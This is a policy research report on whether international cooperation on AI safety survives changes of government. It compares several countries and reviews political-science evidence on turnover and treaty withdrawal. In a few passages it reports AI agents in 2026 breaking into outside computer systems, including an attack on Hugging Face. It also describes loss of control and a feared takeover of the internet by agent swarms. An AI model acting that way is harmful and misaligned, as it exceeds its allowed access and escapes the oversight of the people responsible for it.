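# How durable is international cooperation on AI safety when governments change?

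## What counts as AI safety cooperation, and what does it mean for it to last?

AI safety cooperation is joint work across borders to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It includes shared testing, incident warnings, common standards and agreed limits. Governments held their first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and their declaration named misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity as dangers of the most advanced systems. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* quotes US Vice President JD Vance telling world leaders at a Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future "is not going to be won by ...". In September 2026 the same US administration agreed with China to hold talks on the technology, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported.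 Such large shifts within three years make it hard to know how long any agreement on AI safety will last, and what will happen to it when a government that made it leaves office.

### The risks, and why one country cannot contain them

The severe risks at issue are misuse and loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence on both. AI systems can find weaknesses in software and write malicious code, and criminals and state-associated attackers already use such tools. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that acts with little human oversight) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on weapons is less direct. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

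Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In a milder version, a system acts outside its instructions but people can still stop it. Drawing on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time could not yet cause a full loss of control, but were improving in relevant abilities such as working autonomously.

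No single country can contain these risks, because none controls where AI systems are built or used. The twelve language systems that Bengio and colleagues list as examples come from developers in at least six countries, including the United States, China, France and South Korea. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which anyone can then copy and run. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model kept on a company's servers. A strict law in one country therefore leaves its citizens exposed to models built, altered or misused in another.

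Cooperation carries risks, especially between rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies four risks that a country may face when it works with a rival on the science of AI safety, and concludes that they need to be weighed separately for each area of research. So a government that leaves a joint project may have reasons other than indifference to safety.

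### The forms that cooperation takes

A *binding agreement* creates obligations under international law, whatever each country calls it at home. One example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, although it deals more with human rights and democracy than with catastrophic risks. In US practice, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An *executive agreement* is also binding, but the president concludes it without that vote.

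A *nonbinding understanding* is a declaration, joint statement or memorandum that creates no legal obligation. The Bletchley Declaration is one. Some understandings are thinner still. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*; the two sides put this in no written statement after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

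A *safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its current name. The US Department of Commerce, for example, turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. *Technical standards* are written specifications that companies and regulators in many countries can share. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems.

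A *scientist channel* is regular contact between researchers from different countries who do not speak for their governments. The *International AI Safety Report* comes close to one. Its writers have full discretion over the text, and its advisory panel includes nominees from China and the European Union, though governments and international organisations nominate them.

States and provinces can also cooperate by copying one another's laws or working with foreign regulators. California's SB-53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act is almost identical, as the German Marshall Fund notes. International bodies include the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

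This report discusses the channel between the United States and China separately because the two countries are the leading AI powers and also rivals. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue and on an *incident channel*, a line through which governments warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

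### Three tests of durability

Saying that cooperation "lasted" can mean three different things. *Survival in form* means that the body, text or meeting still exists. *Survival in function* means that it still does the safety work governments set it up to do. *Recovery* means that governments or scientists resume lapsed cooperation, under the old arrangement or a new one.

In a hypothetical case, five countries open a joint office to test powerful AI models before release and share the results. After elections in two of them, the new ministers tell their countries' companies that they no longer have to submit models. Three years later the office still has a director, a budget, an annual meeting and a newsletter about AI and productivity, but it has not tested a model for eighteen months. The office has survived, but it no longer does the work it was set up to do. Cooperation recovers if a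 later government sends models for testing again, or if the five countries give the task to a new office under another name.

Real organisations often end up like this. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified international economic organisations from 1950 onward. She counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress toward its mandate, and about 52% qualified. Another 38% were what she calls zombies, which had open offices and some activity but made little progress, and about 10% were in effect dead. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic pact in North Africa, went dormant four months after its founding in 1988, kept convening until 1994, and then did not meet in full again until 2012. Gray found that a standard dataset coded it as "1", meaning present, throughout. Anyone who judges AI cooperation by counting institutes and summits risks the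 same mistake.

Her percentages do not carry over directly to AI because they describe economic organisations with staff and offices. She warns that agreements existing only on paper need other criteria, since a treaty has no operating costs. A declaration's continued existence is very weak evidence that cooperation has lasted, because a hostile government can leave an old text in place without giving anything up.

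Estimates of how often organisations die outright also vary. *Death of international organizations* finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2015 have ceased to exist. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, writes that over nearly a century they very rarely die outright. The first study's longer period probably explains part of the difference. Many organisations survive on either estimate, and whether they still function is a harder test than whether they exist.

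Gray's 2026 brief measures whether cooperation is lasting by comparing an organisation's meetings and outputs with its own recent record, because organisations differ too much for a common standard. If meetings continue while outputs fall, that suggests stagnation. For a safety institute, the relevant outputs would be models tested, findings shared with foreign partners, and warnings issued. She also asks whether output is low because member governments are unwilling to authorise the work or because staff lack the skill or money to do it. Only the first cause suggests a political problem. If output fell because an institute's engineers left for better-paid jobs, we would learn little from it about the effect of elections.

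High output does not prove that cooperation has lasted either. Gray says explicitly that an active organisation may achieve little, and it may also have moved to other work. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975 to integrate economies, made little progress on trade and from 1990 turned to peacekeeping, with much more success. A comparable move would count as a failure under the test of function used for AI. A safety institute that now measures national competitiveness has stopped doing its original job, even if it is busy and its new work is useful.

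A body that survives only in form can still be useful, because it makes cooperation easier to restart. Gray argues that a dormant body keeps its legal authority, institutional memory and means of coordination, and that governments can reactivate it when politics shift. Her example is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States created in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. By the later 1950s, the aid had wound down and members were still meeting but achieving little. Those meetings gave them a place to renegotiate the organisation's purpose, and in 1961 it became the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

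An organisation can also recover after a member leaves. Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, find that when a region's dominant power leaves an organisation, its exit can prompt reform and bring countries back, though some other withdrawals hasten an organisation's death. Renaming an organisation is not enough for recovery. Gray counts five successive versions of economic cooperation in Central Asia over about twenty years and classifies them as zombies.

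### Three causes of change

The last election is one of three possible causes when a country drops or revives an agreement. Observers tend to point to it, but the other two have different consequences for durability.

A *change of government* means that a new leader or party takes national office. *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll, 2015) argues that foreign policy is most likely to change when the new leader has a different *supporting coalition* from the predecessor. A supporting coalition is the set of groups in society that a leader depends on to gain and keep power, such as business sectors, unions, religious groups or the army. On this view, a successor with the same coalition is a much smaller threat to an agreement.

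A *change of policy under the same leader* involves no handover. Hermann (1990), in *Changing Course*, studied such reversals because people tend to assume that only a new regime can produce a profound shift. His cases include President Sadat of Egypt, who fought Israel and then travelled to Jerusalem, and President Nixon, who had long seen communism as a single aggressive movement before he opened relations with China. US policy on AI is a recent case. There was no election between Vance's speech in Paris and May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of its kind under the Trump administration.

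An *outside event* counts as a separate cause only if it would have influenced any government in office, as a disastrous cyberattack or a sudden leap in what AI systems can do might. Such events can open a *window*, a limited period in which events and politics make a previously impossible agreement possible. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, expects that a striking new capability or a high-profile failure could revive political concern, and advises preparing proposals beforehand.

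Comparing countries can help tell the causes apart. An outside event is the likelier explanation if countries with no new leader shifted the same way in the same months, while a new government is likelier if only the country that had just voted shifted. Often the evidence will not clearly separate the two. Whittlestone considers the shift from "safety" at the Bletchley summit to "action" at the Paris summit the best illustration of how interest in AI safety rises and falls, and lists new governments, competing priorities and a sharper sense of competition as possible reasons. But the host also changed, from Britain to France, so the contrast between the two summits cannot show that any one country changed its position.

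The size of a change matters as much as its cause. Hermann distinguishes four kinds of change: an adjustment in effort, a change of method, a change of goal, and a reorientation of a country's whole foreign policy. He counts the last three as major. Cutting an institute's budget by a tenth would be an adjustment. Replacing shared tests with diplomatic talks would be a change of method, and giving up the aim of preventing severe harm would be a change of goal. The American shift in 2026 looks more like a change of method than a change of goal, since VOA reports that Trump also opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

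### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim to test is that if countries disagree about AI safety for political reasons, agreements are volatile but not permanently blocked. A disagreement is political if each country's position depends on who governs, which groups support them and what has happened recently. The alternative is that disagreements are cultural. They would then come from attitudes to technology or authority that a nation holds across parties and generations, and would continue whoever won an election.

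The inference is uncertain because political positions can be very stable. Hermann cites Goldmann's earlier finding that the likelihood of change depends on how far a government has committed itself to a policy, how much support the policy has at home, and how large a part it plays in the struggle for power. An AI agreement with broad backing and little publicity might survive several elections unchanged. If strategic competition, rather than politics or culture, drives a country's position, as Whittlestone's third explanation suggests, successive governments may also hold much the same view for as long as the rivalry lasts.

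The claim gains support if the same country changes its position within a few years, if the changes follow new coalitions or major events, and if lapsed cooperation resumes when conditions become favorable again. It loses support if positions stay the same when governments change. The first half of the claim would also be wrong if positions shift but agreements mostly keep working, and the second half would be wrong if cooperation does not resume after sympathetic leaders return to power.

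That last failure is the hardest to establish, because the AI record runs only from 2023 to 2026 and recovery can be slow. Older agreements therefore have to supply much of the evidence. The Organization of Central American States stopped operating after 1973, during a conflict between El Salvador and Honduras, and re-emerged under a new name only in 1993. An AI agreement that lapsed in 2025 and has not come back by the end of 2026 may have ended permanently, or it may resume years later.

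## Have national positions on AI safety changed with governments?

The clearest case of a new government changing a country's position on AI safety is the United States after Donald Trump took office in January 2025. In other cases from 2023 to 2026, the link between a change of government and a change of position is weaker. France turned against strict rules under the same president. Britain elected a party that had promised an AI law, but still had no such law more than two years later. In 2026, the same Trump administration moved back toward testing and controls.

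### The United States

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and Congress does not vote on it. Biden's order used a 1950 law on defence production to require companies that trained very large models, meaning those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, to tell the government about the training and hand over the results of their own safety tests.

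Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under the order and to undo anything that hindered American dominance in AI. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, and Trump carried it out on his first day, so the change of government was almost certainly the cause.

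American diplomacy changed too. Under Biden, the United States introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which 193 nations supported, including China. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) judges that several of Biden's international efforts fizzled, or at least lost priority, during 2025.

Vice President Vance set out the new US position at the Paris summit that February. He argued that restrictions would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations, and called for international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it. The United States then refused to sign the summit's closing statement.

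Vance also attacked "ideological bias" in AI. Kraus traces this to a suspicion among some Republicans that talk of AI safety is a cover for a left-wing social agenda. The suspicion had some basis, because the code of conduct for AI developers that the Group of Seven (G7) democracies agreed in 2023 covered misinformation, diversity and climate change as well as severe risks. An administration that dislikes this combination may still accept tests for dangerous capabilities, as the Trump administration did in 2026.

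In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents the order as a sharp turn, though the process is voluntary (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*). Biden's order required companies to report but gave officials no set period with an unreleased model.

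Three months later Trump seemed to reverse his position. The heads of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, had called for more government oversight. Trump answered on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Boak 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). On 26 September, after his summit with Xi, the two governments announced their incident channel. Trump told reporters the same day that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

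Three days later, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes it in *What's In A Name?* (2026) as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for the most advanced models. The accord also provides for oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

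By early December the accord was still voluntary but had deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board should meet to review compliance. No foreign government has a part in these steps, so the accord is evidence about Washington's position, not an example of cross-border cooperation.

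Trump's accord contradicts his rejection of guardrails two weeks earlier less than it seems to, because he rejected limits imposed by government and the accord imposes none. His language about danger did soften afterwards. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November, he again opposed "globalist regulation" but also said that AI had "some bad elements" that leaders had to manage very carefully, as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reported.

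The congressional elections of November 2026 may push American policy further, though they are not a change of government in the sense used here, because Trump stays in office. Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. But the Democrats' 56 Senate seats are well short of the two-thirds needed to approve a treaty or override a presidential veto.

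### The United Kingdom

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the Bletchley summit and founded what is now the AI Security Institute. Labour took power under Keir Starmer in July 2024, with a manifesto that went further than the Conservatives had by promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. But Starmer's government published a plan for AI's economic opportunities and kept postponing the bill to introduce those rules.

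In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, but gave different reasons. Vance had objected to restrictions, while a British government spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Starmer may also have wanted to stay close to Washington. Kraus suggests that foreign leaders trying to calm relations with Trump may hesitate to push AI policies that diverge from his priorities, but this motive is inferred, and the British government has not confirmed it.

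Andy Burnham, also of Labour, became prime minister in July 2026. His ministers at first gave mixed signals about a law. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A technology lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought Narayan was overstating the law. On 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government said it would consider adding AI incidents and near misses to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament.

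On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted "a new conversation about AI" (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He read out a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He proposed that the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's four guardrails: human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and development for good uses.

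Burnham still offered no AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he indicated common international principles should come before further national legislation, and that the government has no timetable for a bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that members of the House of Lords have complained that the comprehensive law promised under Starmer never appeared. The change of party therefore led to a promise of legislation, but after that party changed its leader, the government pursued a diplomatic campaign instead.

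### France, South Korea, Canada and China

France changed its position under the same president, Emmanuel Macron, and before Trump returned to office. In 2022 it proposed extending the European Union's draft AI Act to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. About eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and argued for voluntary self-regulation.

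Kraus attributes the turn to the rise of Mistral, a French AI company that raised 105 million euros in June 2023. Co-founder Cédric O, Macron's former minister for digital affairs, warned that the AI Act could kill the company. This fits the idea of a supporting coalition, except that Macron kept his coalition and one part of it acquired a new interest.

In South Korea, by contrast, the law on AI stayed the same under a new president. Parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024 with almost no votes against, days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. Lee Jae-myung, from the rival Democratic Party, took office in June 2025, and the law came into force on schedule in January 2026. Among other things, it requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks.

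The law probably survived because Lee's party already held a majority in parliament when it passed, and had voted for it. The law was also fairly light. Kraus cites commentators who found it far friendlier to innovation than the EU's AI Act, so neither party had much to gain from repeal.

Canada's federal AI bill did not survive the 2025 change of prime minister, but its AI safety institute did. The bill was part of Bill C-27, a larger package on privacy, and lapsed in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. Trudeau's government had wanted the bill, so its loss was a side effect of the leadership crisis. Mark Carney, also a Liberal, took over in March, and his AI minister said that Canada would put less weight on regulation and more on economic benefit, which looks more like a deliberate change in policy. The institute, founded in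 late 2024, continued under Carney and signed a memorandum with its British counterpart. A bill is more vulnerable to a change of leader than a funded institute because it needs a sitting parliament and a majority that still supports it, while the institute continues unless someone decides to stop it.

China's government did not change in these years, and its diplomatic position was steadier than the American one. It signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement, supported the UN resolution that the Biden administration had introduced, and agreed to talks on AI with Biden and later with Trump. Its domestic policy changed more. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025.

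China's steady position may not be due to its lack of elections. Signing declarations requires little of a government, and a country that trails the leader in AI has an interest in shared rules and knowledge whoever governs it. Xi has also led China throughout, so the record cannot show how a successor would treat his commitments.

### What caused each shift

| Case | New leader or party? | Likeliest cause | Other possible causes |
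|---|---|---|---|
| US revokes Biden's order, January 2025 | Yes, the same day | New government | Very little |
| US refuses the Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes, three weeks before | New government | Sharper competition with China |
| US voluntary model reviews, June 2026 | No | Same leader | New AI capabilities |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Cannot be separated | AI incidents, appeals from company heads, coming elections |
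| UK promises an AI law, 2024 | Yes | New government | Momentum from Bletchley |
| UK refuses the Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes, seven months before | Cannot be separated | American influence, objections to the text |
| UK proposes the Manchester Compact, November 2026 | Yes, four months before, same party | Cannot be separated | The institute's warning, a cyberattack, the G20 presidency |
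| France opposes general-purpose rules, 2023 | No | Same leader | ChatGPT's success and the rise of Mistral |
| South Korea keeps its law, 2025–2026 | Yes | No shift | |
| Canada's bill lapses, January 2025 | Not until March | Leadership crisis | |
| China drops its draft law, 2025 | No | Same leader | Economic priorities |

New governments clearly explain the American break of early 2025 and Labour's promise of a law. Shifts in other democracies in 2025 are harder to attribute to new governments, because so many countries moved the same way at once. Kraus observes that the G7 leaders' statement on AI that June did not contain the word "safety". The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the rollout of the AI Act. In the United States, Colorado's Democratic governor, who had signed a major state AI law in 2024, came to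 support a federal moratorium on such laws.

Sweden and Colorado had not changed leaders, which suggests a common cause outside their own politics. Kraus points to competition with China, pressure from industry, AI's growing commercial success and the influence of the Trump administration. Trump's influence does not fit neatly into the three categories used here, because an American election changes the government in the United States but is an outside event for Sweden or Canada. A change of government in one powerful country can therefore shift the positions of countries that have not voted, although it cannot explain what France did in 2023.

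In the second half of 2026, the British and US governments faced the same run of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Both then paid more attention to severe risks, and the measures they chose overlap. Burnham asks for independent checks on developers and rapid reporting of incidents. The companies in Trump's accord must hire external auditors and monitor whether their models enter other systems in unexpected ways. But Burnham wants the G20 to agree on common safeguards, while Trump rejects international regulation. It seems that the incidents led both governments to act and that who was in power determined how they acted.

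The dates rule out some explanations. Trump signed his order on model reviews in June, so the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face cannot have caused it. Burnham promised in September to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 year, two months before the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he cited to the committee. That attack may have made his language more urgent, but it did not start the policy. Burnham credited the institute and his conversations with AI companies and other leaders. His account is useful but not decisive, because a politician has reason to say that evidence persuaded him.

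The incidents, the appeals from company heads and the approaching elections that surrounded the White House accord all came within about three months. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) describes how candidates from both parties campaigned on worries about AI. The appeals also suggest that policy can change under one leader when the groups around him want something new. Technology companies had lobbied for lighter rules in 2025, but in September 2026 some of their leaders were asking for oversight.

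Elections have changed how urgently leaders speak about severe AI risk much more than they have changed leaders' reluctance to bind companies by statute. Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in 2023, and Trump did the same in 2026. Biden also sought exemptions for private companies before his government signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. In Britain, Sunak, Starmer and Burnham have all governed without a dedicated AI law. Biden's reporting requirement was an exception to this reluctance, and Trump removed it on his first day back in office.

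This record is evidence against the view that national culture fixes positions on AI safety, because American policy changed twice between October 2023 and September 2026 while American attitudes to technology did not. Culture might still limit how far policy moves. What both presidents did is consistent with a lasting American preference for voluntary arrangements, but also with steady lobbying by the same companies.

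### Does "political" mean "reversible"?

If politics and not culture drives positions on AI safety, it is tempting to conclude that countries can regain lost agreements. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. Positions on AI safety are political: they shift with leaders, supporters and events.
2. Conditions that favour cooperation can return after they have gone.
3. When they return, governments can rebuild what they dropped, and their partners still want to work with them.
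4. The rebuilt cooperation still reduces the risk, despite the years without it.

The country comparison supports the premise that national positions depend on leaders, supporters and events. The change in the American position in 2026 gives some support to the premise that favourable conditions can return. Neither shows that governments can rebuild cooperation or that it will still work when they do. Even if all four premises hold, they show only that recovery is possible, and they imply that the next unfavourable government could undo it.

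One objection is that competition with China drives American policy whichever party holds the presidency, so an election will not end it. Biden expanded controls on chip exports to China. In late 2026 the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding new chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, as Lau and colleagues report. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

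The United States and China have cooperated despite their rivalry, under both Democratic and Republican presidents. Biden and Xi agreed to limit AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel the same weekend that Trump boasted of his lead and said he was "not looking to open it up". American policy on chip exports has also shifted during the rivalry. In December 2025, Trump's administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese buyers, and Congress is now trying to tighten the rules again.

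The objection still applies, but more narrowly. Rivalry has not prevented warnings about accidents, which benefit both sides. It is a much more serious obstacle to agreements that would slow the leading country or reveal how its models work, and a friendlier president would face the same obstacle.

**Governments can end AI policies faster than they can create them.** Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI with one signature. In Britain, Labour had a large majority and a manifesto promise to legislate on AI, but did not introduce the bill in more than two years. International agreements take even longer to make, because several governments must agree to start one, while any of them can leave on its own. If an agreement needed five governments, and each favoured it half of the time independently of the others, all five would favour it at once only about 3% of the time.

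That calculation is too pessimistic, because governments do not change their positions independently. Many became more worried about AI in 2023, and many turned toward its economic benefits in 2025. Shared events and American influence make favourable periods overlap more often than they would by chance. American influence can also block an agreement. The G20 works by consensus and the United States is a member, so Burnham's compact needs the consent of a president who says he will not allow globalist regulation.

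Rebuilding is also faster when there is something left to build on. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, told the committee that Sunak, a Conservative, deserved credit for founding the institute, which Burnham called a global asset. Three years after its founding, he was relying on the institute, and the warning he read out came from its staff. Some lost cooperation has returned within a single presidency. The British institute resumed tests of advanced models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the Trump administration had blocked access for testers outside the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A president can also replace an executive order as quickly as he can revoke one. Trump's June order restores some of the government's view of new models, but it is weaker than Biden's because compliance is voluntary rather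 than mandatory.

**Time lost when an AI safety agreement lapses may not be recoverable.** Older agreements often dealt with problems that changed slowly, so a trade pact that lapses for ten years can resume with much the same purpose. AI systems improve during a lapse, and an agreement that would have been adequate at the start may be too weak by the end. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that the British institute warned in a letter that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

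Trump issued his own order on model reviews about sixteen months after revoking Biden's order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that he feared a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Others in the industry may find this exaggerated. But if dangers can develop that fast, a gap of sixteen months, which is ordinary in politics, is longer than the time available to respond. Burnham has partly accepted this point. He wants the Manchester Compact signed in November 2027, but has said that governments may have to start on safeguards before then.

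Governments also learn over time, which partly offsets the harm of delay. Governments in late 2026 know more about how AI agents behave outside their limits than the governments at Bletchley did, and they can write more precise agreements. An agreement made in 2023 might have needed replacing anyway. But this helps only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, which no election can guarantee.

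The harm done by a gap in cooperation depends on what lapsed. Joint testing can resume with the next model, and a channel for reporting incidents is useful as soon as it reopens, although neither can make up for warnings missed in between. But restoring a limit on releasing dangerous models does nothing about open-weight models already released.

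## Do new governments usually abandon what their predecessors agreed?

New governments usually keep what their predecessors agreed. Over the past century, democracies mostly kept their alliances, their voting habits at the United Nations and their sanctions when a leader with different supporters took power. Formal exits from international organisations are rare, and about half of the countries that leave come back. Trade is the exception. It shifts with governments even in democracies, and some parts of AI safety resemble it. American AI policy has also rested largely on presidential decisions, which are not subject to many of the checks that kept older commitments stable.

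### Why a new leader may keep an old policy

A new leader needs both a motive and an opportunity to drop a predecessor's agreement. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, argue that democracy reduces both. The motive comes from having a different coalition of supporters. For example, a president whose voters work in export industries wants different policies than one whose voters fear imports.

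Successive leaders of a democracy tend to share supporters because each needs so many. *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023) contrasts the United States, where a leader needs about half the vote, with an oligarchy, where the support of 5% of the population may be enough. If two successive leaders each win 55% of the same electorate, at least 10% of voters must have supported both. Two oligarchs who each rely on 5% of the population may have no supporters in common. Democratic leaders also compete for voters in the middle, which draws them toward similar policies.

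Mattes uses this overlap to explain why President Biden changed so little of Trump's trade policy, since both men wanted the votes of blue-collar workers. In Germany, Olaf Scholz's Social Democrats were already part of Angela Merkel's government when he succeeded her in December 2021. Mattes saw little change in German foreign policy until Russia invaded Ukraine a few months later, which was not a result of the election.

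Even a leader who wants to break an agreement may not be able to. During Trump's first term, Congress stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia and voted overwhelmingly in support of NATO, the Western military alliance. A South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the country is still a member. Officials can also slow a leader down. President Duterte of the Philippines announced that he would move away from the United States and toward China, but the American alliance was so embedded in his bureaucracy's work that the shift largely didn't happen.

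### What a century of leader changes shows

To test the theory, Leeds and Mattes needed to know which new leaders relied on different groups from their predecessors. Their dataset on leaders' support first covered 2,412 leaders in 169 countries from 1919 to 2008, according to Rice University's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016). They extended it to 2018 for the later book. They then examined whether countries broke military alliances, how far their votes in the UN General Assembly moved from one year to the next, whether they ended sanctions they had threatened or imposed, and how much their imports from each partner changed.

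Policy on alliances, UN votes, sanctions and trade changed more when the new leader had a different supporting coalition. For sanctions, this pattern appears only when the United States is excluded, because it kept its sanctions in place so consistently that it hid the effect. After a change of coalition, democracies were at least as stable as other countries on alliances, UN votes and sanctions, and often more so, but their trade policy shifted too.

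The alliance result is the most relevant to broken promises. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) examined alliances between two countries from 1919 to 2001 to see whether either partner ended them before the scheduled date. Early termination became more likely when a nondemocracy's supporting coalition changed, but such changes had no effect in democracies.

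That finding is encouraging but has limits. Governments choose their allies, and they probably sign alliances mainly where they expect their successors to agree. The study also measures only whether treaties formally stay in force. An ally can cut joint exercises or cast doubt on whether it would fight, and neither would count as termination.

Evidence also suggests that new leaders still influence policy under outside pressure. Matthew DiLorenzo, a political scientist at Old Dominion University, and Bryan Rooney found that leader turnover had consistent effects on UN voting across a wide range of international conditions, according to the university. A shared external danger may therefore not be enough to keep policy steady after a change of government.

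Trump's first term is an obvious challenge to the claim that democracies are stable. He left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact, on taking office, and later the Paris climate accord, the nuclear deal with Iran and the Open Skies agreement on surveillance flights. Mattes acknowledges these withdrawals but argues that his presidency still fits the theory, because the United States stayed in NATO and the largest changes came in trade. This defence is only partly convincing. Climate cooperation and arms control are outside the four areas she and Leeds measured, and an agreement on severe AI risk would resemble climate and arms control agreements more than a military alliance.

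### Threats to leave, exits and returns

Leaving an international organisation is a more visible break, and it is also uncommon. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. The rate has not risen recently. Governments threaten to leave much more often than they leave, and by some calculations they do not carry out about 90% of these threats.

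A threat to leave can still change an agreement. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for delivering mail between countries. He withdrew the threat after winning lower costs for the United States. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see most withdrawals as a last attempt to bargain after quieter methods have failed. A government could use such a threat to weaken a shared testing regime for AI models without any member leaving.

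A leader's ideology does not reliably predict whether a country will leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between withdrawal and nationalism or populism, since many nationalist and populist governments stay in. Countries are more likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from those of other members, or their relative power is declining and they expect to have less influence later. On AI, the United States is already an outlier among governments that want common rules, and it leads the technology. This research therefore suggests that an American government may be more tempted to threaten to leave if it sees that lead shrinking.

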